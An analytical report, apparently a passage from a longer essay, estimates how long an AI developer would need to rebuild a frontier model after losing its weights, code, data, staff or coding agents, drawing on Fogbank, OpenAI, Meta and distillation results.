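With a gradient of 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls by 0.00025. If the rate is too high, the weights overshoot and the error climbs, while a rate that is too low makes the steps so small that training takes weeks longer. Developers usually raise the rate at the start of a run and then lower it gradually. The best schedule depends on the model's size and on how much text each step uses, so a team can't simply copy one from a small open model.

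The run record also lists the order of the training data. If the error jumps at step 40,000, engineers can look up the documents used in that step, return to an earlier checkpoint, and either skip those documents or reproduce the fault. A team rebuilding the model could remove them before starting.

Meta published the daily log its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, an open model from 2022. It records hardware failures, restarts and when the engineers lowered the learning rate because training had become unstable. A log like this helps a later team judge whether a run is healthy. *gpt 4.5* quotes a member of OpenAI's team who, when asked how often a run looked really bad and then turned out fine, guessed about half the time. A rebuilding team would have fewer false alarms if it could compare its run with the lost model's error curves.

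Failed experiments are the part of the record that is hardest to reconstruct, because they leave no trace in the finished code. Some ideas help small models but hurt large ones. To find these, developers fit a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts error from the amount of computing. A simple version is

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the computing used and the developer estimates *a* and *b* from small runs. Suppose the existing method has *a* = 4.0 and *b* = 0.050, and a new one has *a* = 3.9 and *b* = 0.045. If *C* = 1 stands for the smallest trial, the new method's error there is 2.5% lower. Beyond about 160 times as much computing, it does worse, and at 10,000 times its error is about 2% higher. A team without the record might try the idea again, see the early gain and build the flaw into a three-month run.

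Before training GPT-4.5, OpenAI tested for this problem with a series of trial runs, some of them very large. A model's reported cost can leave out such work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, for example, that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 covered the final training but not earlier research and experiments.

OpenAI also uses its codebase to test models. The company judges a base model by how well it predicts text that wasn't in its training data, and one team member said OpenAI's private code was the best such text they had. A developer that used its code this way and then lost it would lose a sensitive measure of whether a rebuilt model matched the original.

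### Knowledge that no repository holds

Even complete files leave out some of what the staff know, such as which warnings they can ignore or why they abandoned a promising approach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how developers could protect what the paper calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. A developer can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its insights are spread across code, laptops, internal documents, conversations and people's memories.

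Some of the most valuable insights are also among the easiest to pass on. The experts thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The report is about theft and contains little about loss, but insights that are hard to guard because copies are scattered should also be hard to destroy. A fault that deleted every weight and repository would still leave the staff's memories, any printed notes and perhaps some old laptops.

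A team rebuilding a model needs hundreds of details that fit together, whereas a thief can profit from one good idea. An engineer may remember that the learning rate fell during training but not the numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar distinction between an idea that fits into a few sentences and a large pipeline, which is harder to steal because it is complex. That complexity also makes a pipeline harder to reconstruct from memory.

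Good security can also increase the risk of losing knowledge. The report's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means limiting each insight to fewer people and places. Suppose each person who knows a certain method has a 20% chance of having left by the time the developer needs it. If five people know it and they leave independently, the chance that all have left is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, compared with 20% if only one person knows it. In practice, colleagues often leave together to join a rival, so 0.03% is too low. A sealed offline archive would reduce the risk without giving more people daily access.

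Insights also lose value with time. According to the RAND report, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If other organisations published improvements at that rate, about eight months of them would make up for a forgotten trick that had doubled training efficiency. But developers now keep many of their best methods secret, so a rebuilding team might have to find some of the improvements itself.

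### Fogbank

Fogbank, a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads, is the best-known case of a lost production method. One of those warheads is the W76, which the United States manufactured between 1978 and 1987. In the early 1990s, the government decided to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the plant. In 2000, it decided to resume production to refurbish the W76. By then, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US warheads, had lost almost everything it knew about making the material.

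The NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blames the difficulty of building a new plant and the retirement of experienced staff. The Government Accountability Office had found that the agency kept few records in the 1980s and that almost everyone with the expertise had left. Both accounts could be largely true if a written recipe survived but wasn't enough to make the material.

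A 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal supports that reading. The first new batches were faulty because modern cleaning removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original process had depended on that impurity, but the people who ran it hadn't known. So keeping all the staff and their notes might not have prevented the problem.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* describes three solutions that the laboratories tried at once. They built a new plant for $50 million, made small amounts at a temporary site and developed a less hazardous substitute. Production succeeded in spring 2008, about eight years after the decision to restart. But the NNSA dates the production problems to the 2007 fiscal year, so solving them took between six and 18 months. Much of the remaining time presumably went on planning and construction.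 Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the work only needed higher priority, and that some people had used the trouble to argue for designing new warheads.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that documents can't replace experienced weapons designers. Some of what designers know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Most later nuclear programmes took longer than the first American one, although they knew that a bomb was possible and some had information about its design. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing and testing weapons, the ability to make them could partly disappear.

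AI developers differ from weapons laboratories in ways that should make recovery much faster. Fogbank's makers had years to retire, whereas an AI developer's staff would still be at work just after a weight wipe. The developer would also still have its data centres. Engineers can test an idea on a small model within hours, while weapons designers have been unable to run nuclear tests for decades. Many other organisations also train large models, so a developer can hire people with recent experience.

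Code also preserves details that its programmers never noticed. If a bug in a data filter happened to improve the old model, rerunning the code would reproduce the benefit, as long as the developer had also kept the right library versions. A written recipe would probably leave the bug out, and an engineer rewriting the filter from memory would probably fix it. The Fogbank problem is therefore most likely to recur at a developer that has lost its code and is working from documents.

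Records help only if someone keeps and organises them. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures from the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, dating from 1952 to 1989. The plant made most of the plutonium cores still in US weapons. By contrast, *Chasing Fogbank* (Desmond, 2016), published in a Microsoft magazine for programmers, describes lost and incomplete documentation.

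### Retraining GPT-4 and rebuilding Meta's software

An estimate from OpenAI suggests how much surviving code, records and staff could reduce the work of rebuilding a model. In a podcast about GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with everything the company now knew and had. A member of the GPT-4.5 team guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

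The guess assumes an ideal case in which a company has kept all of its software, records and experienced staff and is rebuilding a model it surpassed long ago. GPT-4 was about two years old by then, and OpenAI had since built systems for a much larger run. A developer rebuilding its newest model would be working closer to the limits of its software, as OpenAI was with GPT-4.5. It would need more than ten people, though probably far fewer than the first time, because it would already have solved the problems of that run. The guess also covers only the number of people, and the length of the training run would still depend on the chips.

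Meta's case is closer to losing the software. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, Meta set up a new research unit under Alexandr Wang and released Muse Spark in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026), Wang wrote that Meta had rebuilt its AI stack "from scratch" in nine months, with new infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the technical work more narrowly, as a rebuild of the pretraining stack with improvements to the model's design, the training method and the choice of data. Under that description, Meta could still have reused a good deal of older code and text.

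In those nine months, Meta had to hire people, run experiments, and train and test the model, as well as write software. If training and testing took four to five months, as in the earlier examples, the new stack and the research behind it took about as long. Meta was trying to improve on its old methods, which takes longer than restoring them. It says the new methods match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing. It also delayed the release after the model fell short of rivals in internal tests.

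In other ways, Meta had an easier task than a developer recovering from a total loss. It still had the weights of its earlier models, and Muse Spark is small by design, so its training run may have been short. Meta also hired researchers from rival developers, who brought knowledge that its own repositories didn't contain. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the company offered such researchers packages said to reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Even so, Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index at its release, with 52 points against 57 for each of the two leaders.

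These rough estimates of the delay in a rebuild assume that a developer has coding help as good as before:

| Lost | Still available | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | Training code, staff | One to four weeks |
| Training code | Run record, staff | Two weeks to two months |
| Training code and run record | Staff | One to three months |
| Most of the experienced staff | Training code and run record | One to four months |
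| All three | Money, chips and open frameworks | Six months or more |

The time in the first row is short because the staff remember the main choices and can find many of the settings in the code. The estimate for lost staff is the least certain, since it depends on how many experienced people the developer can hire and how soon they can start. In the last row, a developer couldn't easily tell when it had finished, because nobody would remember which problems the old code had solved.

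### When the coding agents are gone too

AI agents now write most of the code at leading developers. If those agents run on the developer's own models, wiping the weights also removes the agents, just when the developer has the most code to write. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday in its research organisation. Until June, agents had worked fewer workdays than humans.

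Running time isn't the same as useful work. If an agent-workday is worth a fraction *v* of a human one, then

output per human workday = 1 + 3.1*v*.

If *v* is 0.3, output is 1.93. Losing the agents then nearly halves output, so a two-month software rewrite takes almost four months. If the developer finds substitutes four-fifths as useful, *v* is 0.24 and the rewrite takes 2.2 months. Any reasonable substitute therefore prevents most of the delay.

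As with a lost judge model, the developer could rent a competitor's model or download one with public weights. The rented model would probably be stronger, but still weaker than the one the developer lost, because companies that build frontier models can use them internally before releasing them, as The Rundown AI points out. Renting also exposes private code to a competitor, which the developer can avoid by running a downloaded model on its own chips.

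Renting would be expensive but affordable for a large developer. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each ran more than $7,000 of agent computing a day at the company's public prices. If 1,000 people each used $7,000 a day, three months would cost about $630 million.

AI agents are better at some parts of the work than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

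The saving in human time is smaller than the success rates suggest, because someone has to check the results and redo the failures:

human hours = tasks × (hours to check + share failed × hours to do by hand).

For 1,000 tasks that would each take a person three hours, with half an hour to check each result, the formula gives these totals:

| Kind of task | Success rate | Human hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
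| No agents | – | 3,000 | – |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 2,750 | 8% |
| All research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 2,120 | 29% |
| Checking training runs | 79% | 1,130 | 62% |

The table probably understates what agents contribute, since a person can often rescue a failing attempt with a hint. When OpenAI's agents succeeded at four-to-eight-hour tasks, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. But the rates come from a company with its code and documents intact, and agents would probably do worse with fewer examples to follow.

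The weakness in inference code matters for a rebuild because generating answers with such code takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. A developer that had lost its own inference code could start with vLLM, a free program for running language models, and have engineers adapt it during the three months of pretraining.

Staff may also be out of practice at some of the work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions. If the agents vanished, researchers would again need help from colleagues, who would have spent months on other work and might never have read some of the agents' code.

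## Which losses matter most when the repositories survive

A code repository stores text files and a history of every change to them. An AI developer's repositories usually hold its training programs, run settings, data filters and instructions for building RL environments. Very large files and databases that grow every day, such as annotators' comparisons, go into bulk storage instead. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, list Olmo 3's code, datasets, checkpoints and training logs as separate downloads. If only the repositories survive an accident, a developer could have all of its programs but almost none of the data they run on.

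RL environments are usually split between repositories and bulk storage. The build instructions are small text files that fit in a repository, but the finished container, called an image, is far bigger. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) compares seven ways of preparing environments for 200 public code projects, and the average image size ranged from 1 to 4.1 gigabytes depending on the method. A million images would therefore need about one to four petabytes. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a method that reduced one collection from 295 gigabytes to 13.5 by not storing full images, but most developers still keep images in bulk storage.

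A lost image is much easier to replace if the repository holds the instructions for building it than if it holds only a reference to it. In the task-building system that *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes, each task refers to its image by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. The digest can confirm that a copy found elsewhere is identical, but nobody can rebuild a lost image from it. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) published the build instructions and grading scripts for 45,320 coding environments and put the finished images in a separate store, so anyone who lost that store could build the images again.

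The comparison below assumes that the repositories hold all code and settings, the recipe for the corpus, the annotators' guidelines, the list of books chosen for training, and build instructions for some of the environments. Bulk storage holds everything else, including private test questions and the old model's scores.

### Losing only the weights

A developer that loses only the weights has to repeat the final training run. The rerun takes five months, counting the three months of pretraining and one of post-training used in the examples so far, plus a month of testing. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model with 70 billion weights, supports the pretraining figure. It estimates that training the model takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips once the software is running properly. The main run's 6 million chip-hours would fill only 61 of those days, so about a third of the time goes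 to failures, restarts and other overhead. Ettinger and colleagues followed their first nine days of post-training with another 21 days of reinforcement learning to get a better model.

In the tables, "evidence" marks a range taken from reported cases, and "assumption" marks one that depends on at least one guess. The label applies to both the lead time and the delay. Each delay is what that loss would cause on its own.

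| Artifact | First needed | Lead time | Basis | Best substitute | Delay after slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Day one | 47–90 days | Evidence | A weaker public model | Already in the five months |
| Reward model | End of month 3 | 2–5 days, once the base model exists | Assumption | A public reward model | 2–5 days |
| Pass rates for RL tasks | End of month 3 | 2–5 days, once the base model exists | Assumption | The lost model's records | 2–5 days |
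| Judge models for RL | End of month 3 | 1–4 weeks | Assumption | A rented or public model | None |
| Page classifiers and text generators | Not needed | – | – | Their stored output | None |

The reward model and the pass rates can be ready in the same week, so the whole rebuild takes about five months and a week. A developer that insisted on making its judge from its own new base model would need another month.

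### Losing the weights and the bulk data

The weights-only delays still apply here, but the missing data causes much longer ones.

| Artifact | First needed | Lead time | Basis | Best substitute | Delay after slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Day one | 2–6 weeks | Assumption | A public corpus | 1–2 weeks, starting with the first pages cleaned |
| Model-written text | End of month 2 | 4 days to 6 weeks | Assumption | Text from a public model | None |
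| Licensed archives | End of month 2 | 1 week to 6 months | Assumption | More web text | None to 4 months |
| Books chosen for training | End of month 2 | 1–3 months | Assumption | More web text | None to 1 month |
| Users' conversations and coding sessions | End of month 3 | 3–9 months | Assumption | Tasks written by staff or models | 0.5–6.5 months |
| Human comparisons | End of month 3 | 2–6 weeks, once the base model exists | Assumption | AI judges | 2–6 weeks |
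| RL environments | End of month 3 | 2.5–12.5 months | Assumption | Vendors' copies and generated tasks | None to 9.5 months |
| Private tests | End of month 4 | 2–4 months | Assumption | Outside testers' own tests | None |
| The lost model's scores and answers | End of month 4 | Impossible to recreate | – | Published scores | None, but a match is hard to prove |

Every range is an assumption because no developer has reported a loss like this one. To get a total, suppose the developer goes without any archives, books and user sessions that arrive late, and accepts a slightly weaker model. Four quantities then set the finish:

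finish = max(max(*c* + 3 + *p*, *e*) + 1, *q*) + 1.

Here *c* is the number of months until there is enough text to start pretraining, *p* is the extra time for new comparisons after pretraining, and *e* and *q* are the months when the environments and the private tests, respectively, are ready. The 3 is the number of months for pretraining, and the two 1s are for post-training and testing. If *c* and *p* are zero and everything else is ready on time, the formula gives the five-month rerun.

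Suppose the first text is ready in two weeks (*c* = 0.5), the comparisons take an extra month (*p* = 1) and the tests take four months (*q* = 4). Suppose also that, as in the earlier case, the developer recovers half of its million environment tasks and 5,000 people write the rest in 6.25 months. Pretraining and the comparisons are finished at 4.5 months, so post-training has to wait for the environments. Post-training then ends at 7.25 months and testing at 8.25, 3.25 months later than in a plain rerun.

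Taken separately, the losses of text, comparisons and environments would cause delays of 0.5, 1 and 3.25 months, or 4.75 months in all. The actual delay is only 3.25 months because the developer replaces the text and comparisons while it waits for the environments. A backup of the environments would therefore have brought the finish forward by 1.75 months, to 6.5 months, while a backup of the text or the comparisons would have made no difference to the finish date.

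### What changes the ranking

Other losses rank first when the inputs change. In the next table, the loss that matters most is the one whose backup would have saved the most time.

| Inputs | Finish (months) | Delay (months) | Loss that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.25 | 3.25 | Environments |
| No environments recovered | 14.5 | 9.5 | Environments |
| Half recovered, five hours per task instead of ten | 6.5 | 1.5 | Comparisons |
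| Four-fifths recovered | 6.5 | 1.5 | Comparisons |
| Four-fifths recovered, AI judges make most comparisons (*p* = 0.25) | 5.75 | 0.75 | Web text |
| Four-fifths recovered, recipe for the corpus missing (*c* = 2.5) | 8.5 | 3.5 | Web text and its recipe |
| Four-fifths recovered, test writing starts after pretraining (*q* = 7.5) | 8.5 | 3.5 | Private tests |

Rebuilding the environments determines the finish date only if it takes more than 4.5 months, which would require people to write more than 360,000 of the million tasks by hand. Whether a developer would fall below that number depends on how many copies its vendors have kept and how well tasks can be built automatically.

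Vendors that have kept copies are the quicker source. If there are no copies, a data company can still shorten the work by supplying more people. One founder told Barber and Denain that the established companies are valuable mainly because "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire.

Automatic building has become much faster, but most of what it produces isn't useful for training. Fu and colleagues used 64 machines to process about 572,000 proposed code changes. Agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2 built each environment and tested it before and after the repair, much as SWE-rebench does. Building 45,320 environments cost $891,000. The team then spent $576,000 having models attempt the tasks, discarded those that were impossible or too easy, and kept about 9,000. The total comes to $163 per environment kept, slightly less than the cheapest tasks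 that vendors sell.

The largest reported collection is *SWE-Universe* (2026), with 807,693 coding environments that Alibaba's Qwen team built automatically. Fu and colleagues could use a fifth of their own collection. The same share of *SWE-Universe* would give a developer about 160,000 tasks, reducing the 500,000 hand-written tasks in the example to 340,000, just under the threshold. The usable share might be smaller for a frontier model because more of the tasks would be too easy for it.

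A developer can also avoid building a separate container for every task. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes nine shared images, each with the software that one field commonly needs. A model can then write new tasks in a single pass, without several rounds of repairs to each container.

All of these methods work best for code and common software. For a developer whose RL tasks are mostly of that kind, 6.5 months is the most plausible total, and losing the comparisons matters most. The 8.25-month total fits a developer that relies on secret tasks written by experts, whose most important backup is the environments.

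### Losing everything but the staff

If the repositories are gone too, the staff have to rewrite the code and work out the recipes again before full pretraining can start.

| Artifact | First needed | Lead time | Basis | Best substitute | Delay after slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and run record | Day one | 1–3 months | Assumption | Open frameworks | 1–3 months |
| Web text and its recipe | Day one | 1–3.5 months | Assumption | A public corpus | 1–3.5 months |
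| Books, with no list of titles | End of month 2 | 3–9 months | Assumption | More web text | 1–7 months |
| Licensed archives | End of month 2 | 1 week to 6 months | Assumption | More web text | None to 4 months |
| Users' conversations and coding sessions | End of month 3 | 3–9 months | Assumption | Tasks written by staff or models | 0.5–6.5 months |
| Comparisons and guidelines | End of month 3 | 1–3 months, once the base model exists | Assumption | AI judges and public comparisons | 1–3 months |
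| RL environments | End of month 3 | 2.5–12.5 months | Assumption | Vendors' copies and generated tasks | None to 9.5 months |
| Private tests and test software | End of month 4 | 2–4 months | Assumption | Open software, outside testers | None |

Suppose that separate teams restore the code and the text recipe in two months, and that comparisons under new guidelines take two extra months. Post-training can't start before month 7. Without build instructions, the developer recovers fewer environments, so suppose people have to write 700,000 tasks by hand. That takes 8.75 months, and the rebuild finishes after 10.75 months. If four-fifths of the environments were still recoverable, it would finish after nine months. The environments matter relatively less here because the developer has to do so much other work before using them.

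Meta's nine-month rebuild matches the lower total, but it only weakly supports the estimates because it was a planned improvement rather than a recovery. The finished model's weaknesses are more informative. Meta acknowledged performance gaps in coding and long agent tasks, which models learn largely from RL environments, though the model's small size could also explain those gaps.

### The claim that a wipe costs only a rerun

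A developer whose repositories survive has arguably lost little more than the price of another training run. MIRI makes a similar point in its essay on deterrence, saying that a developer can restart training after sabotage. The developer would avoid repeating much of its R&D computing spending, since Denain and Wu found that final runs account for only a minority of it. This argument holds only if four premises are true.

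A repository can look complete when many of its files only point to data stored elsewhere, and staff may not find out until they try to use them. Build instructions can also fail. Fu and colleagues found that builds failed most often because the network timed out while the container was downloading its software. They solved this by preparing base images in advance and keeping local copies of the code projects, but both would normally be in bulk storage.

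Small gaps do little harm in environments made from public code. In the test on 200 code projects, the best method produced working builds for 180 without any stored instructions, and a model trained without a tenth of its coding tasks won't be noticeably worse. A developer can also find the gaps beforehand by trying to rebuild a small model on empty machines. The same isn't true of comparisons, user records or private tests, because no program can regenerate people's choices. The argument's premise is therefore true if only the weights are lost, but false if the bulk data is lost too.

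Surviving material may need changes before it works with a new model. According to *gpt 4.5*, OpenAI couldn't reuse GPT-4's training software unchanged for GPT-4.5. Old comparisons, RL tasks and post-training settings may also suit the lost model better than the new one.

But GPT-4.5 was a much bigger model than GPT-4, whereas a rebuild can use the same design on the same machines. Adjusting the settings doesn't take long either. For fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates at once for 36 hours, then took about 12 hours to evaluate the results and choose a checkpoint. The objection is serious only if the developer trains a larger or better model instead of restoring the old one. It may well want to, because its competitors will have advanced by the time the rebuild is finished.

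The staff may not be able to use all of the surviving code, because they may never have read some of what AI agents wrote. This problem is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had been doubling about every month.

On the other hand, a rented agent can read and explain code that another agent wrote, and the staff still know what the code is for. The premise seems to hold for now if the staff stay. It would fail if the people who understood the system left at the same time, or if the developer had no outside agent good enough to work on its code.

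**Other models can replace the helper models.** Downloadable replacements are weaker than the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap could be even larger if the lost model was one the developer hadn't yet released.

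SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and finds that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. Both findings can be true, because open models can catch up faster within each era while closed developers keep starting new ones. Many helper jobs also don't require the best model. Fu and colleagues built their environments with DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, and rewriting web pages is easier still. The premise is weakest for judging difficult answers and for writing solutions to problems that only the lost model could solve.

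The argument therefore holds for a developer that loses only its weights. A developer that also loses its bulk data must do more than rerun training, and the rebuilt model may be somewhat worse than the original.

### How far an adequate substitute falls short

A substitute is adequate if training can continue with it, and equal if the finished model is as good as it would have been with the original. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives some idea of the difference. It examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. A developer rebuilding a model may not be short of computing power, but it would rely on the same kinds of copying.

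Outsiders can copy a method well, but not completely. Google DeepMind at first revealed only the outline of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team produced its own version, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, although it may have used about half the computing. A developer that still had its repositories would start with the details that the academics had to work out.

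Speed can vary greatly too. Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models about two weeks after their announcement.

The clearest measurements are for training on another model's outputs, usually called distillation. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

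| Model | Weights in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The size of the shortfall depends on the test. The 7-billion-weight model is less than five points behind R1 on MATH but more than 22 points behind on GPQA. A developer that tested its rebuilt model only on MATH might conclude that the substitute was nearly as good. Relying on people's preferences can also make a gap look small. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, yet OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

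Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. It also expects developers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own mistakes in many environments. A stronger teacher model can therefore reduce the number of environments a rebuild needs, but it can't replace them all.

If the helper models are four months behind the frontier and the rebuilt model ends up equally far behind, a rebuild that finished after 6.5 months would need about four more months of progress to match the lost model, for a total of 10.5 months. This is close to a worst case, since the helpers would affect only part of the training, but the four-month delay is longer than any single artifact causes in the 6.5-month rebuild.

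A developer that led the field would have the most trouble, because distilling from any other model would not recover all of the lost model's capabilities. Only the lost model's own saved answers would work as well. DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 16 gigabytes, small enough to back up alongside the code.
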